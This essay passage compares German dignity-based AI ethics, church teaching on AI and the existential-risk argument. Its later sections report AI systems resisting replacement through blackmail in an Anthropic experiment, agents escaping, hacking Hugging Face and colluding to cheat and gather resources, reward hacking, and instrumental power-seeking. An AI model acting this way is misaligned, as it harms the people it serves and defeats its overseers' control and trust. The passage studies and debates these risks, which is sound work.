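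American lawyers can raise a similar worry on other grounds, but they mostly have to show that a system is inaccurate, biased or procedurally unfair. If it is none of these, a German critic can still argue that it violates human dignity, a legal principle that outranks ordinary legislation. When an American or British ethicist says that a machine violates dignity, this is usually a philosophical claim that no court has to accept.

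### The Ethics Council's question

In October 2020 Wolfgang Schäuble, then President of the Bundestag, asked the German Ethics Council to study the ethical questions raised by the relationship between humans and machines. The Council, an independent body that advises parliament and government, published its formal Opinion, *Humans and Machines*, on 20 March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT.

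The Council's key question is whether the use of AI expands or diminishes human authorship and the conditions for responsible action. "Authorship" refers to people's experience of themselves and others as the originators of events. The Council regards it as a basis of autonomy, and Kant based dignity on autonomy, so the question is closely related to the object formula. A person who loses enough authorship becomes the object of other people's decisions. The Council's English summary uses these terms and rarely if ever the word "dignity", although the Council's 2018 annual conference included a session on how AI challenges human dignity.

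The Council holds that only people can act and bear responsibility, so a person must always answer for the result of a task handed to a machine. To find that person, the Council asks who is responsible, to whom, for what, before which authority and under which norm. It then asks how far the machine replaces human activity, and whose options this expands or reduces.

In medicine, the Council wants all relevant patients to have access to an AI tool once careful studies show that it is better than conventional treatment. It also warns that doctors may lose skills they no longer practise. It rejects replacing doctors completely, even where staff are short, because patients with complex conditions need a person who is responsible for their treatment. It takes the same view of teachers. The Council accepts tutoring software with a narrow purpose and proven benefits, but is sceptical about using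 cameras and microphones to measure pupils' attention. Some members would allow such monitoring if it improved learning and respected privacy, while others wanted to ban it in schools.

On public communication, the Council is mainly concerned that platforms select what people see to hold their attention and sell advertising. It recommends outside checks on how platforms choose and remove content, better data access for researchers, and an option to see content without personalisation. It also suggests that Europe consider a publicly run alternative to commercial networks.

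### An example from public administration

The fourth field is public administration, where officials increasingly use software to predict what will happen to a person or what the person will do. The Council's full German text, *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), discusses several cases, including child protection. A social worker who suspects violence in a family has to decide whether to remove the child. A wrong decision either way harms the child, who needs both protection from violence and the bonds formed within the family.

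The Council cites international studies in which statistical forecasts were clearly more accurate than the largely intuitive judgement of experienced staff. Dutch researchers tested a Californian questionnaire with ten indicators of neglect and ten of abuse, and found it quite accurate. Tools from New Zealand and Pennsylvania did worse, partly because they relied on faulty data. Indicators such as receiving welfare or raising a child alone can also perpetuate existing prejudices. But the Council accepts that a good tool expands what a social worker can do and benefits the child.

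Its main example of diminished authorship comes from Austria's public employment service, which developed software that sorts jobseekers into three groups (high, medium and low) by their chances of finding regular work within a set period. The service uses these groups to decide what advice and support to offer. Caseworkers may move someone to another group, but they have to record and justify the change.

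Caseworkers keep the formal power to decide, but the Council warns that they may gradually stop using it. Agreeing with the software takes no effort, while disagreeing takes time and an argument that may have to satisfy a superior. The Council also argues that a forecast based on people with similar records can't replace a conversation with the jobseeker. German welfare law is meant to enable people to live in accord with human dignity, so officials have to find out what each person needs, and that person has to take part in finding out. Researchers at the Austrian Academy of Sciences, on whom the Council relies, found that the software served a restrictive budget policy, so its categories were not neutral to begin with.

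As a remedy, the Council suggests examining whether officials should have to justify following the software's advice instead of departing from it. They could then no longer accept the advice without reviewing it. The proposal is concrete enough for an office to adopt, but it could do harm where the software is more accurate, because busy social workers might go back to relying on intuition. The Council notes both dangers but does not settle how much accuracy an office should give up to keep its staff thinking for themselves.

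At the Ethics Council's press conference, the philosopher Judith Simon, who chaired the working group, gave a more general reason for caution. Even if software calculates a 99 per cent probability that someone will commit a crime, she said, nobody can know whether that person belongs to the other one per cent. This is true of every forecast, including a doctor's, and the Council does not object to doctors acting on probabilities. Her argument is strongest where the state is about to punish people or deny them something, because they can then demand a reason that concerns their own conduct or needs.

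### Digital humanism

Julian Nida-Rümelin, the working group's vice-chair, had already defended a similar position with Nathalie Weidenfeld in *Digitaler Humanismus* (2018). Their digital humanism starts with the person who acts, rather than with the person whom others act upon, as the object formula does. It holds that people direct their own lives because they can weigh reasons and answer for what they do. At the press conference, Nida-Rümelin said that people can neither hand their responsibility over to machines nor share it with them. He opposed both the idea that a human being is a highly developed machine and describing AI in human terms. Both give people an excuse, because nobody is responsible for anything if people are machines, and an official can blame the software if machines are like people.

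The Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism (2019) has a more practical purpose. Hannes Werthner, a computer scientist at Vienna's technical university, initiated it, and many of the signatories were also computer scientists. They demanded that humans continue to make decisions that could affect human rights, that regulators act against technology monopolies, and that developers share responsibility for what they build. They wanted people to shape technology according to human values, and much of that work happens during design, whereas the Ethics Council is mainly concerned with what happens once a hospital or an office uses a system.

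This interest in design brought digital humanism closer to AI safety. *Perspectives on Digital Humanism* (2022), a collection that Werthner co-edited, contains a chapter by Nida-Rümelin on the limits of AI and one by Stuart Russell on how to keep control of machines more capable than their makers. Although the two did not write together, Russell's inclusion shows that digital humanists were willing to discuss his problem.

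### The charge of vagueness

In 2003 the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in the *British Medical Journal* that dignity is a useless concept because it means no more than respect for persons and their autonomy. Engineers have a further reason to complain, because an instruction not to treat people as mere objects contains no error rate or threshold, and people on opposite sides of a dispute can both appeal to it, as they do over assisted dying.

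Defenders reply that courts regularly apply the concept, including to software. In February 2023, a month before the Ethics Council published its Opinion, the Constitutional Court struck down a rule that allowed police in Hesse to search across databases with a program from the American company Palantir. According to the Ethics Council, the judges objected that the rule set no adequate threshold for using the program. The case concerned the right over one's own data, which the court had partly derived from dignity forty years earlier.

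EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing, and the Ethics Council explains this rule in terms of the object formula. But it has questioned whether the rule is too narrow, since officials who formally decide for themselves may still follow the software. The EU's Court of Justice addressed part of this problem in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Since 2021, German law has also prohibited the software in self-driving cars from weighing people by personal characteristics such as age when the car cannot avoid endangering one person or another.

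In the 1970 telephone case, the majority admitted that the formula can only indicate where to look for violations, because the law often makes people comply whatever their interests are. They upheld most of the surveillance rules, while three dissenting judges used the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion. Enders (2010), in *The Right to have Rights*, interprets the dignity clause as "a right to have rights", which suggests that much of dignity's effect comes through more specific rights. The software cases fit this reading, because judges and legislators had to turn dignity into a data right or a traffic rule before engineers could apply it. Macklin is therefore right that the word alone gives little guidance, but German courts and parliaments have spent decades making it more precise.

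### Which risks the method leaves out

To make dignity precise in this way, judges usually need a case involving someone who has been wronged or expects to be. The Ethics Council works similarly. It takes a particular use of AI in a particular institution and asks how it affects the staff and the people they serve. Welfare software, for example, has an office that runs it, staff who use it and claimants whose lives it affects. A future system that might escape its developers' control has no users yet, belongs to no hospital or school, and has harmed nobody, so this method offers no point at which to consider it.

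The Council openly excluded the subject. In the German text, it mentions artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as terms from debates about a possible "singularity" and about transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits. It then says that they will play no role in the rest of the text. In the Council's account of reason, machines do not really think or act. This helps explain the exclusion but does not fully justify it, because a system could cause a catastrophe without meeting the Council's definition of an action.

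The Council does consider large and distant dangers. In its 2023 recommendations, it warns of dependence on digital infrastructure, the loss of skills across a whole society, and early decisions that later generations find hard to reverse. In its 2024 opinion on climate justice, it discusses future generations at length. In both cases, however, it starts from technologies and emissions that already exist.

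German law has also dealt with catastrophes that have not happened. In 1978 the Constitutional Court ruled on the fast-breeder reactor under construction at Kalkar. It held that the state must guard against such dangers but need not exclude every conceivable accident, and that citizens have to live with the uncertainty that remains at the limits of practical reason. In 2021 it told parliament to plan climate policy beyond 2030, because delay would later deprive the young complainants of much of their freedom.

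The commitment to dignity does not itself exclude catastrophic risks from AI. Article 1 obliges the state to protect dignity as well as respect it, and the Council's questions about responsibility could apply to a company training a dangerous system, which would be responsible to everyone the system might harm. But the Council would still lack a way to decide how seriously to take a danger that nobody has yet seen, and existential risk research begins with that question.

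### The 2026 opinion on minors online

The German Ethics Council has used the same method in its recent work on digital issues. In October 2025 Julia Klöckner, President of the Bundestag, asked it about protecting children and teenagers online. Its answer of 11 June 2026, summarised in *No blanket social media ban for children and teenagers* (2026), contains 13 recommendations. The Council opposes a legal minimum age for social media because young people also need to take part in digital life and learn to manage it. It argues that addictive algorithms, manipulation and violent content also occur outside social media, and that a ban could drive children towards chatbots, which are even less regulated.

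The Council would prefer rules that fit the risks of each service, meaning the harm it may do to young users. It also wants stricter enforcement against providers, and wants youth protection law to cover chatbots and image generators. It accepts age limits for some services, such as pornography, but opposes estimating people's ages by tracking what they do online, and prefers checks that run mainly on the user's device. It also wants parents to involve children in decisions about their digital lives, and politicians to consult young people before making the rules.

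## Theology and the Churches on AI

Kant bases human dignity on autonomy, which makes it hard to explain why people with little or no autonomy, such as newborn babies and patients in a coma, have dignity. German judges protect their dignity anyway. Christian theologians can justify this because they don't think human worth depends on autonomy or any other ability.

### The image of God, the gift and the limit

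Their reason begins with the first chapter of Genesis, where God creates human beings in his own image. Theologians have long disagreed about what the image is. Thomas Aquinas placed it in the intellect, and on that reading a machine that reasoned well might seem to share it. Gerhard von Rad, a Protestant Old Testament scholar in Heidelberg, compared it to the statues ancient kings set up in provinces they could not visit. On his reading, human beings represent God on earth and answer to him for it. Karl Barth, the Swiss Reformed theologian, placed the image in a relationship, because God addresses people as "you" and enables them to address one another the same way. If von Rad or Barth is right, a machine does not come to share the image by becoming more capable.

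In January 2004, Jürgen Habermas, who is not a believer, debated Joseph Ratzinger, the future Pope Benedict XVI, at the Catholic Academy in Bavaria. Habermas described the equal dignity of all people, and their equal claim to respect, as a translation of the religious idea that humans are made in the image of God. He said this translation saves what is valuable in the idea for people who do not share the religion.

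The second point is that dignity is a gift. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from two Vatican departments, says that a person's worth does not depend on skills, cognitive achievements or success. Its examples are an unborn child, an unconscious person and an old person who is suffering. Protestants reach the same conclusion through Luther, who taught that God accepts people regardless of what they achieve. This matters for AI because if human worth depended on performance, it would fall each time a machine performed better.

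In secular terms, people do not earn their basic standing and cannot lose it by becoming useless. But this version leaves out the believer's account of who gives people that standing and why every human being receives it. A secular reader has to explain why membership of one species should count, and the philosopher Peter Singer has argued for fifty years that it should not. The usual secular answer is that nobody can be trusted with the power to decide which human beings matter. That is a good reason for a rule protecting everyone, but the theologians say more about why the people it protects have worth.

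The third point is about human limits. *Artificial intelligence needs to be disarmed* (2026), from the Vatican's Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, reports how Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández explained this part of Pope Leo's letter at its launch. He said Leo regards limitation as part of what a person is, not as a defect to remove, whereas people usually understand progress as overcoming human limits. Hans Jonas made a similar case without religion in a 1992 essay on mortality. He argued that the old have to die to make room for newcomers who see the world for the first time, and that humanity would stagnate without them.

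Agony in surgery looked like a fixed part of being human until doctors began to use anaesthetics in the 1840s, so anyone who defends human limits has to say which ones. Theologians usually name mortality, dependence on others and having a body, but medicine pushes against all three, including in hospitals the Church runs.

### The technocratic paradigm

The papal line on technology goes back to *Laudato si'* (Francis, 2015), an encyclical, or formal teaching letter, about the environment. In it, Francis blamed ecological damage partly on a "technocratic paradigm", the habit of treating efficiency and control as the measure of everything. He argued that technology now absorbs everything into its "ironclad logic", and that choosing a life with aims even partly independent of it means going against the culture. In 2023 Francis summed up the paradigm as the belief that goodness and truth follow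 automatically from technological and economic power.

Much of this came from Germany. Francis was quoting Romano Guardini, an Italian-born priest who taught in Munich and thought that technology ultimately advances for the sake of power. Guardini spoke in the same Munich lecture series as Heidegger in 1953. In 1986 the future pope went to Frankfurt to work on a doctoral thesis about Guardini, which he never finished. Francis was more hopeful than Heidegger. He praised medicine and engineering, and thought people could free themselves from the paradigm, as when a cooperative of small producers chooses a less polluting method.

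*Antiqua et nova* applies the paradigm to AI. In an essay of the same title, Alexander Filipović, a German social ethicist who teaches in Vienna, explains that the note gathers several years of Vatican statements into a single outline. The note warns that a few companies control the main applications and that nobody can oversee all the data behind them. It also warns that although people set the goals of AI systems, as the systems learn more independently, people may become less able to keep them serving human purposes. This resembles AI safety researchers' concern about control. In its pages on war, the note mentions some AI researchers' fear that such technology could threaten humanity's survival, and calls for serious attention to the danger.

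### The argument of *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo XIV signed his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, and it was released on 25 May. The Vatican's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) points out that he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's response to industrial capitalism. Anna Su, a legal scholar in Toronto, describes in The Immanent Frame's *The Pope’s love letter to humanity at the dawn of AI* how Leo opens with two building projects from the Bible. The builders of the Tower of Babel want to be self-sufficient, while Nehemiah gathers a community to rebuild ruined Jerusalem.

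In paragraph 104 Leo argues that technology is not neutral. Developers put choices and priorities into a system when they design it, so it is too late to start asking moral questions once someone uses it. The Austrian software that sorted jobseekers is one example. This does not mean that every technology is bad or that users have no responsibility.

In paragraph 107, on alignment, Leo argues that making AI follow a morality is not enough if a few people decide what that morality is. Anthropic guides its AI model Claude with a document it calls a constitution. According to the National Catholic Reporter (2026), the document's listed contributors include three Catholic thinkers, one of them a Vatican bishop. Anthropic consulted more widely than it had to, but it chose whom to ask and which advice to take, so Leo's objection still applies.

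Existential risk researchers have also worried about developers imposing their own morality. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, partly to prevent this. Leo wants people to take part in such decisions, whereas Yudkowsky would have had a machine work out what they would want. An existential risk researcher would also point out that it hardly matters whose values developers choose if they cannot make a system follow any, a problem Leo's argument does not address.

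In paragraph 110 Leo calls for people to "disarm" AI. At the launch he said he had chosen the word deliberately and linked it to the Church's long campaign against nuclear weapons. He wants to free AI from ways of thinking that make it an instrument of domination, exclusion and death, and Su takes him to mean that states and companies should give up the quest for dominance. A change of motive is harder to verify than nuclear disarmament, where inspectors can count warheads. Leo also asks governments to regulate AI companies, and regulations can be enforced. Existential risk researchers have their own reason to want the race for dominance to end, since competitors in a hurry are likely to neglect safety.

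In paragraphs 115 to 117, Leo criticises transhumanism for assuming that frailty is a design flaw. He doesn't deny that people should want to become more than they are, and Fernández stressed that Christians also feel called to go beyond themselves. They expect God to answer that call, and don't think a person must first leave the body behind or stop needing others.

Su thinks this account of human beings leaves out too much. She recalls Aquinas's view that people acquire virtues by practising them and lose them through disuse. If AI makes people's decisions and shapes how they grieve, they may have fewer chances to practise patience or courage, and may then lack the judgement that Leo asks them to use. Her worry resembles the Ethics Council's concern about doctors losing their skills, but it extends to a person's whole character.

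### Christopher Olah at the Vatican

Leo presented the letter alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies what happens inside AI models. The Church had been talking to Silicon Valley for nearly a decade in meetings called the Minerva Dialogues, according to the USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026). Even so, a Vatican official told the National Catholic Reporter that the Church doesn't usually invite an outsider to such a presentation.

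In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) admitted that every leading AI company, including his own, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He named commercial survival, the research race, geopolitics, pride and ambition, and asked for critics who are free of them. He then asked the Church to consider the global poor, because AI may displace a great deal of labour while its profits go to a handful of rich countries. He also asked it to consider what a flourishing human life would look like among such machines, and what the models themselves are. His team had found internal states in them that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and he said he did not know what that meant.

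This last remark went against paragraph 99, in which Leo denies that AI has experiences. Four months later, Hale (2026) reported in the *New York Times* that the paragraph had nearly kept Olah away. Hale wrote that Olah saw an advance copy, proposed withdrawing, and with his team privately urged the Pope's advisers to take machine consciousness seriously. According to The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026), he went because he felt a responsibility to voice his concerns.

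Olah asked for people who insist on safety but did not mention extinction or a loss of control over AI, so the most prominent meeting so far between the Church and an AI company did not address the main concern of existential risk research. Readers elsewhere have engaged with the letter more thoroughly. The American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who does fear extinction from AI, summarised each numbered paragraph in *RTMH*. *Tech industry workers gather to read Pope Leo's A.I. encyclical* (Dulle, 2026) reports on three gatherings at which religious and non-religious people from the AI industry read the letter together.

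### Protestant and Catholic theology in German

Statements by the Evangelical Church in Germany, the national body of German Protestants, cannot bind anyone's conscience. Its 2021 memorandum on digital freedom applies each of the Ten Commandments to digital society. In a 2022 book on the ethics of digitalisation, Wolfgang Huber, a former chair of the church's council, rejects both euphoria and talk of apocalypse, and blames some of the confusion on words such as "autonomous" and "intelligent". In his view, computers are machines that people build and operate and can switch off if they have to, but AI safety researchers doubt that this will always be possible.

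Protestants have treated human extinction as a matter of faith before. In 1982 the leadership of the Reformed Federation in Germany declared that a Christian's attitude to nuclear weapons touches the confession of Christ itself, and rejected them with "a no without any yes". Protestant theologians therefore have no general reason to leave such dangers to others.

Much of the Catholic discussion takes place in church academies, which hold public conferences for people of any belief or none. In *zur debatte* (2023), the journal of the Catholic Academy in Bavaria, Markus Vogt, who teaches Christian social ethics in Munich, replied to the philosopher Stefan Sorgner, a leading defender of transhumanism. Vogt counts a hearing aid that restores normal hearing as therapy, and one that lets its wearer hear frequencies no healthy ear can detect as transhumanist in the usual sense, though Sorgner uses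 the word more broadly.

Vogt doesn't want to ban everything beyond that line, and he thinks Francis Fukuyama's description of transhumanism as the world's most dangerous idea lacks nuance. He objects mainly to transhumanism's picture of the person and its standard of success. Transhumanists often treat the body as a replaceable tool of the mind, a dualism that he considers foreign to the Bible. Sorgner makes a long and healthy life the ethical standard, but Vogt values health for what it lets people do, and thinks that merely maximising it gives life no purpose.

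Speakers at the academy's philosophy conference in October 2023 disagreed about AI itself. Schießl (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, reports that Michael Reder, a Munich philosopher, denied that any machine could act morally, since none has consciousness. His colleague Benjamin Rathgeber thought AI was new because it sets its own ends and no longer serves only as a means. Rathgeber's view is much closer to what existential risk researchers fear than the Vatican's view that AI pursues goals people have given it. Anna Puzio, a former doctoral student of Filipović's, went further and argued that robots and animals acquire their own agency in their relationships with people.

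### Julian Müller's reply to longtermism

Few German theologians have answered Anglo-American existential risk research as directly as Julian Müller, a doctoral student in practical theology in Tübingen. He wrote an essay on effective altruism and longtermism for the online magazine feinschwarz in 2023. He takes his definitions from Bostrom and from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher of existential risk, and says in a footnote that Jonas already had the substance of Bostrom's idea.

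Müller's first objection concerns distance. In Singer's example, someone walking past a shallow pond must rescue a drowning child even if it ruins their clothes, and Singer argues that people owe as much to children far away. Müller wrongly accuses Nicholas Beckstead, whose 2013 thesis became a founding text of longtermism, of openly recommending that the child drown if it comes from the Global South. Beckstead wrote that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. A theologian can object to this argument without exaggerating it, because it ranks people by what they are likely to achieve, which the idea of dignity as a gift rules out.

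His second objection is that longtermists play down climate change in favour of a danger from AI for which there is much weaker evidence. Climate change is already killing people, many of them in the countries that did least to cause it. In *The Precipice* (2020), which Müller cites, Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe within a century at about one in a thousand for climate change and one in ten for unaligned AI. These are one philosopher's estimates, and climate science is far firmer. But the strong evidence that warming kills people doesn't show that it could end humanity, so Müller and Ord are partly answering different questions. Müller would object to Ord's choice of question. He contrasts academics who ponder humanity's potential from the safety of an Oxford post with Jörg Alt, a Jesuit who glues himself to roads in climate protests.

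### The charge of a secular apocalypse

Müller also thinks that longtermists tell a story of salvation. In his summary, industrial progress has brought humanity to a precipice, and those who get past it enter a radiant future with room for some 10^58 more intelligent lives. He says even Hegel would have been astonished at such faith in progress. He also quotes Émile Torres, a former longtermist, whose best-known essay calls longtermism a "secular credo". Vogt makes a related charge against the transhumanism of Elon Musk and others, in which he finds traits of a secular doctrine of salvation, though he is discussing their hopes rather than fear of extinction.

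The argument has a long German history. In *Meaning in History* (1949), Karl Löwith, another Jewish student of Heidegger's who had to leave Germany, argued that modern theories of progress are secular versions of Christian hopes for the end of time. The American scholar of religion Robert Geraci applied a similar analysis to AI in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), comparing predictions that people will upload their minds to computers with ancient Jewish and Christian visions in which the faithful leave a corrupt world and receive perfect bodies.

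Apocalyptic writers tell readers that theirs is the decisive generation and that a few people have understood the signs, which gives ordinary work enormous meaning. Something similar may help explain why young people give up other careers for AI safety, and why outsiders sometimes find the field's certainty off-putting. People in the field have noticed the risk of thinking this way. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), co-edited by Bostrom, includes a chapter by the sociologist James Hughes on how end-times thinking can make people fatalistic or overconfident about real dangers.

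The comparison with Christian apocalyptic belief fits the hopes about AI better than the fears. Early Christians longed for the end because God would then put the world right, but existential risk researchers expect no rescue and work to prevent the end. Günther Anders described the nuclear threat as an apocalypse without a kingdom to follow. He happily called himself an apocalyptic, but only in order to be proved wrong. Anyone who dismisses Bostrom for apocalyptic thinking would have to dismiss Anders as well.

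In *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966), Hans Blumenberg replied to Löwith that the idea of progress could resemble Christian belief about the end of history without descending from it. He argued that Christians expect the end to break into history from outside, while people who believe in progress extend into the future a trend they think they can already observe. People who fear AI also extend such a trend. They may do so wrongly, but then a critic has to show where they go wrong.

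Even if the belief were proven to have a religious origin, that would not make it false. Georges Lemaître, the physicist who proposed in 1931 that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of Genesis. In 1965 astronomers reported faint radiation coming from every direction in the sky, which Lemaître's theory could explain but Hoyle's rival theory could not easily.

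The charge does give a reason to examine the evidence more strictly, because people have often believed the end was near and have been wrong every time. The American preacher William Miller calculated that Christ would return by 1844, and when Christ did not, some of Miller's followers chose new dates. It is fair to ask AI forecasters what would change their minds. But the poor record of such predictions is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction.

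Müller's own theological alternative is modest. In response to longtermists who seem to know where history is going, he cites the Jesuit Karl Rahner, who wrote that the future remains dark. Rahner's warning is good, but it applies equally to anyone who is sure AI will never threaten humanity.

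## The case for putting existential risk from AI first

Existential risk researchers would agree with Rahner that the future is dark, but they see this as a reason to act. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that the first human-made existential risk was the 1945 atomic bomb test, because some people had feared it would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as a risk because people have to act on what they know at the time, and in 1945 some doubt remained.

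### From a definition to a field

Bostrom was at Yale when he published that paper, three years before he set up the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. AI had a modest place in it. He ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the ways intelligent life might suddenly die out, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine turns the whole solar system into a computer, killing that person in the process.

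He also listed disasters that don't involve sudden extinction. In a "whimper", a later civilisation slowly loses almost everything people value. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity". Pope Leo, who has criticised transhumanism, would hardly call that a disaster. But people can accept the argument about AI without hoping for posthumanity.

Yudkowsky's institute was founded in 2000 and later moved to Berkeley. The Cambridge centre followed in 2012, and Russell's centre, also in Berkeley, opened in 2016. By then Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had made AI the field's main concern. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the field, lists the organisations now working on the problem, including government institutes in Britain and the United States and AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

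On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The statement shows how far the worry had spread among experts, but it doesn't argue that the worry is justified.

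### AI that exceeds human abilities

Many people in the field turn to Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) for the argument. Carlsmith focuses on AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with more power.

He sees no reason why human ability should be the upper limit. Nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, and the brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. Engineers can build computers without these limits. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at Yudkowsky's institute, points out that programs that play the board game Go went from never having won a match against a professional to beating the best players every time within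 about a year.

Jobst Landgrebe, a German entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith reject this premise in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that the brain is a complex system that nobody can capture in a mathematical model, so no computer will ever match it. But engineers can outdo the brain without copying it, as the Go programs show.

Recent progress also counts against Landgrebe and Smith. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, began to do hours of software work in 2025. By March 2026 Anthropic had a model that could hack as well as a national intelligence service. Programming and hacking are easier to train than most skills because a computer can check whether an attempt has worked. Progress in diplomacy or military command may be slower,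 but a system that hacks this well already has one of the abilities that concern Carlsmith.

### Intelligence without human goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that high intelligence does not always come with good intentions, so we can't assume a very capable AI would be safe. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence, meaning skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, could go together with more or less any final goal. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who does not care about any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. The man's preference is bizarre, but he could still be brilliant at planning around it.

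Müller and Cannon (2021) reply in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the field uses "intelligence" in two senses. They argue that an AI would need general intelligence, like that of humans but greater, to escape human control. General intelligence lets people reflect on their goals and revise them for ethical reasons. A chess program cannot do this, but it is also not a threat. On their view, the orthogonality thesis is true only of machines like the chess program.

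This is a good objection to picturing superintelligence as a chess program with more computing power. It is less reassuring about an AI that can reflect, because that AI would have to judge its goals by values it already holds. Bostrom points out that an agent usually has a reason to keep its present goals, since it is less likely to achieve them if its future self wants something else. People who think hard about ethics also don't all reach the same conclusions.

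*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a critique from within effective altruism, objects that people infer that a hostile AI is likely from the fact that one is possible. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does concern only what is possible. It removes one reason for confidence that advanced AI will be benign, but it doesn't establish which goals real systems will have.

A 2025 experiment shows how easily those goals may shift. Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. Afterwards the model was still capable, but in about a fifth of its answers to a set of questions unrelated to code, it gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave people.

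### Power as a means to other ends

An AI could seek power without anyone giving it that goal. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, and Bostrom after him, that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI can't finish its task if it is switched off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't care about its own survival. Money, computing power and influence also help with most tasks. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence.

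Carlsmith thinks an AI that seeks power would differ from other dangerous technologies, such as radioactive material, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread. The AI would work against the people trying to stop it, and might be better at planning than they are.

Thorstad thinks the field moves too quickly from the claim that power is useful to the prediction of catastrophe. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that AI systems would want power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it. He thinks neither the usual arguments nor a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues shows this. The theorem is meant to show that keeping one's options open helps with most possible goals.

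Thorstad is right that the usefulness of power is not enough to show that an AI would seize it. But Carlsmith's argument does not require every AI to seize power, since a few powerful systems might do enough damage. Thorstad stays out of the bank because of his other values. Much of this dispute is about training, because whether an AI will have such values depends on how its developers train it.

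There is now some evidence that AI systems resist replacement and seek resources. In an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025, AI models handled the email of a fictional company. They learned that an executive was about to replace them and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of the trials. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so this figure is a poor guide to ordinary use.

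In 2026, AI agents misbehaved without anyone staging it. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and in July hacked other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources. Yudkowsky has long predicted disaster and is not neutral, but OpenAI has published its own account of the Hugging Face attack. The agents behaved much as Omohundro and Bostrom would have expected, but they did not try to take power from humanity as a whole, so the gap that Thorstad describes remains.

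### What training produces

Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding it for some behaviour and hoping it learns the goal they had in mind, rather than writing that goal in line by line. Stuart Russell illustrates how this can fail by imagining a superintelligent system whose makers tell it to cure cancer as fast as possible. It gives every living person tumours because that is the quickest way to test millions of drugs.

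Real failures have been milder. One AI agent, rewarded for keeping as few dry tomato plants in view as possible, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when researchers gave it plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. A more advanced system could also hide a bad goal so that people wouldn't correct it.

Thorstad, who gives these examples, thinks they tell us little about advanced AI. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for the right moral reasons. He also argues that systems make fewer strange generalisations as their training covers more situations.

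His test refutes a literal reading of Russell's story, since a system that can plan a worldwide medical trial will understand that nobody wants one. But a model's answers about ethics are weak evidence of what it will do when it has a task to complete. A fraudster can explain why fraud is wrong, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face could presumably have explained what was wrong with hacking.

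Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, expects better grading of AI systems' work to help for the next few generations of models. But according to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

### Competition between developers

Carlsmith doubts that uncertainty about alignment will make developers wait, because a company that releases a risky system keeps the profits while everyone else shares the danger. Christiano adds that AI companies guard their systems badly. If a company paused to make a powerful model safe, another country might steal it. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, thinks this makes it harder for developers to stop even after they discover that a system is dangerous.

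The 2023 statement is evidence for this premise, because Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed its warning about extinction and then went on building more powerful models. Olah's admission at the Vatican about the pressures on AI companies also supports it.

Competition can also favour safety, because businesses will not pay for an agent that hacks their suppliers. Governments can impose rules on all competitors at once, as they have partly done with nuclear weapons. Most people in the field hope governments will do this, so they mean the premise as a forecast of what will happen without new rules.

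### From premises to a probability

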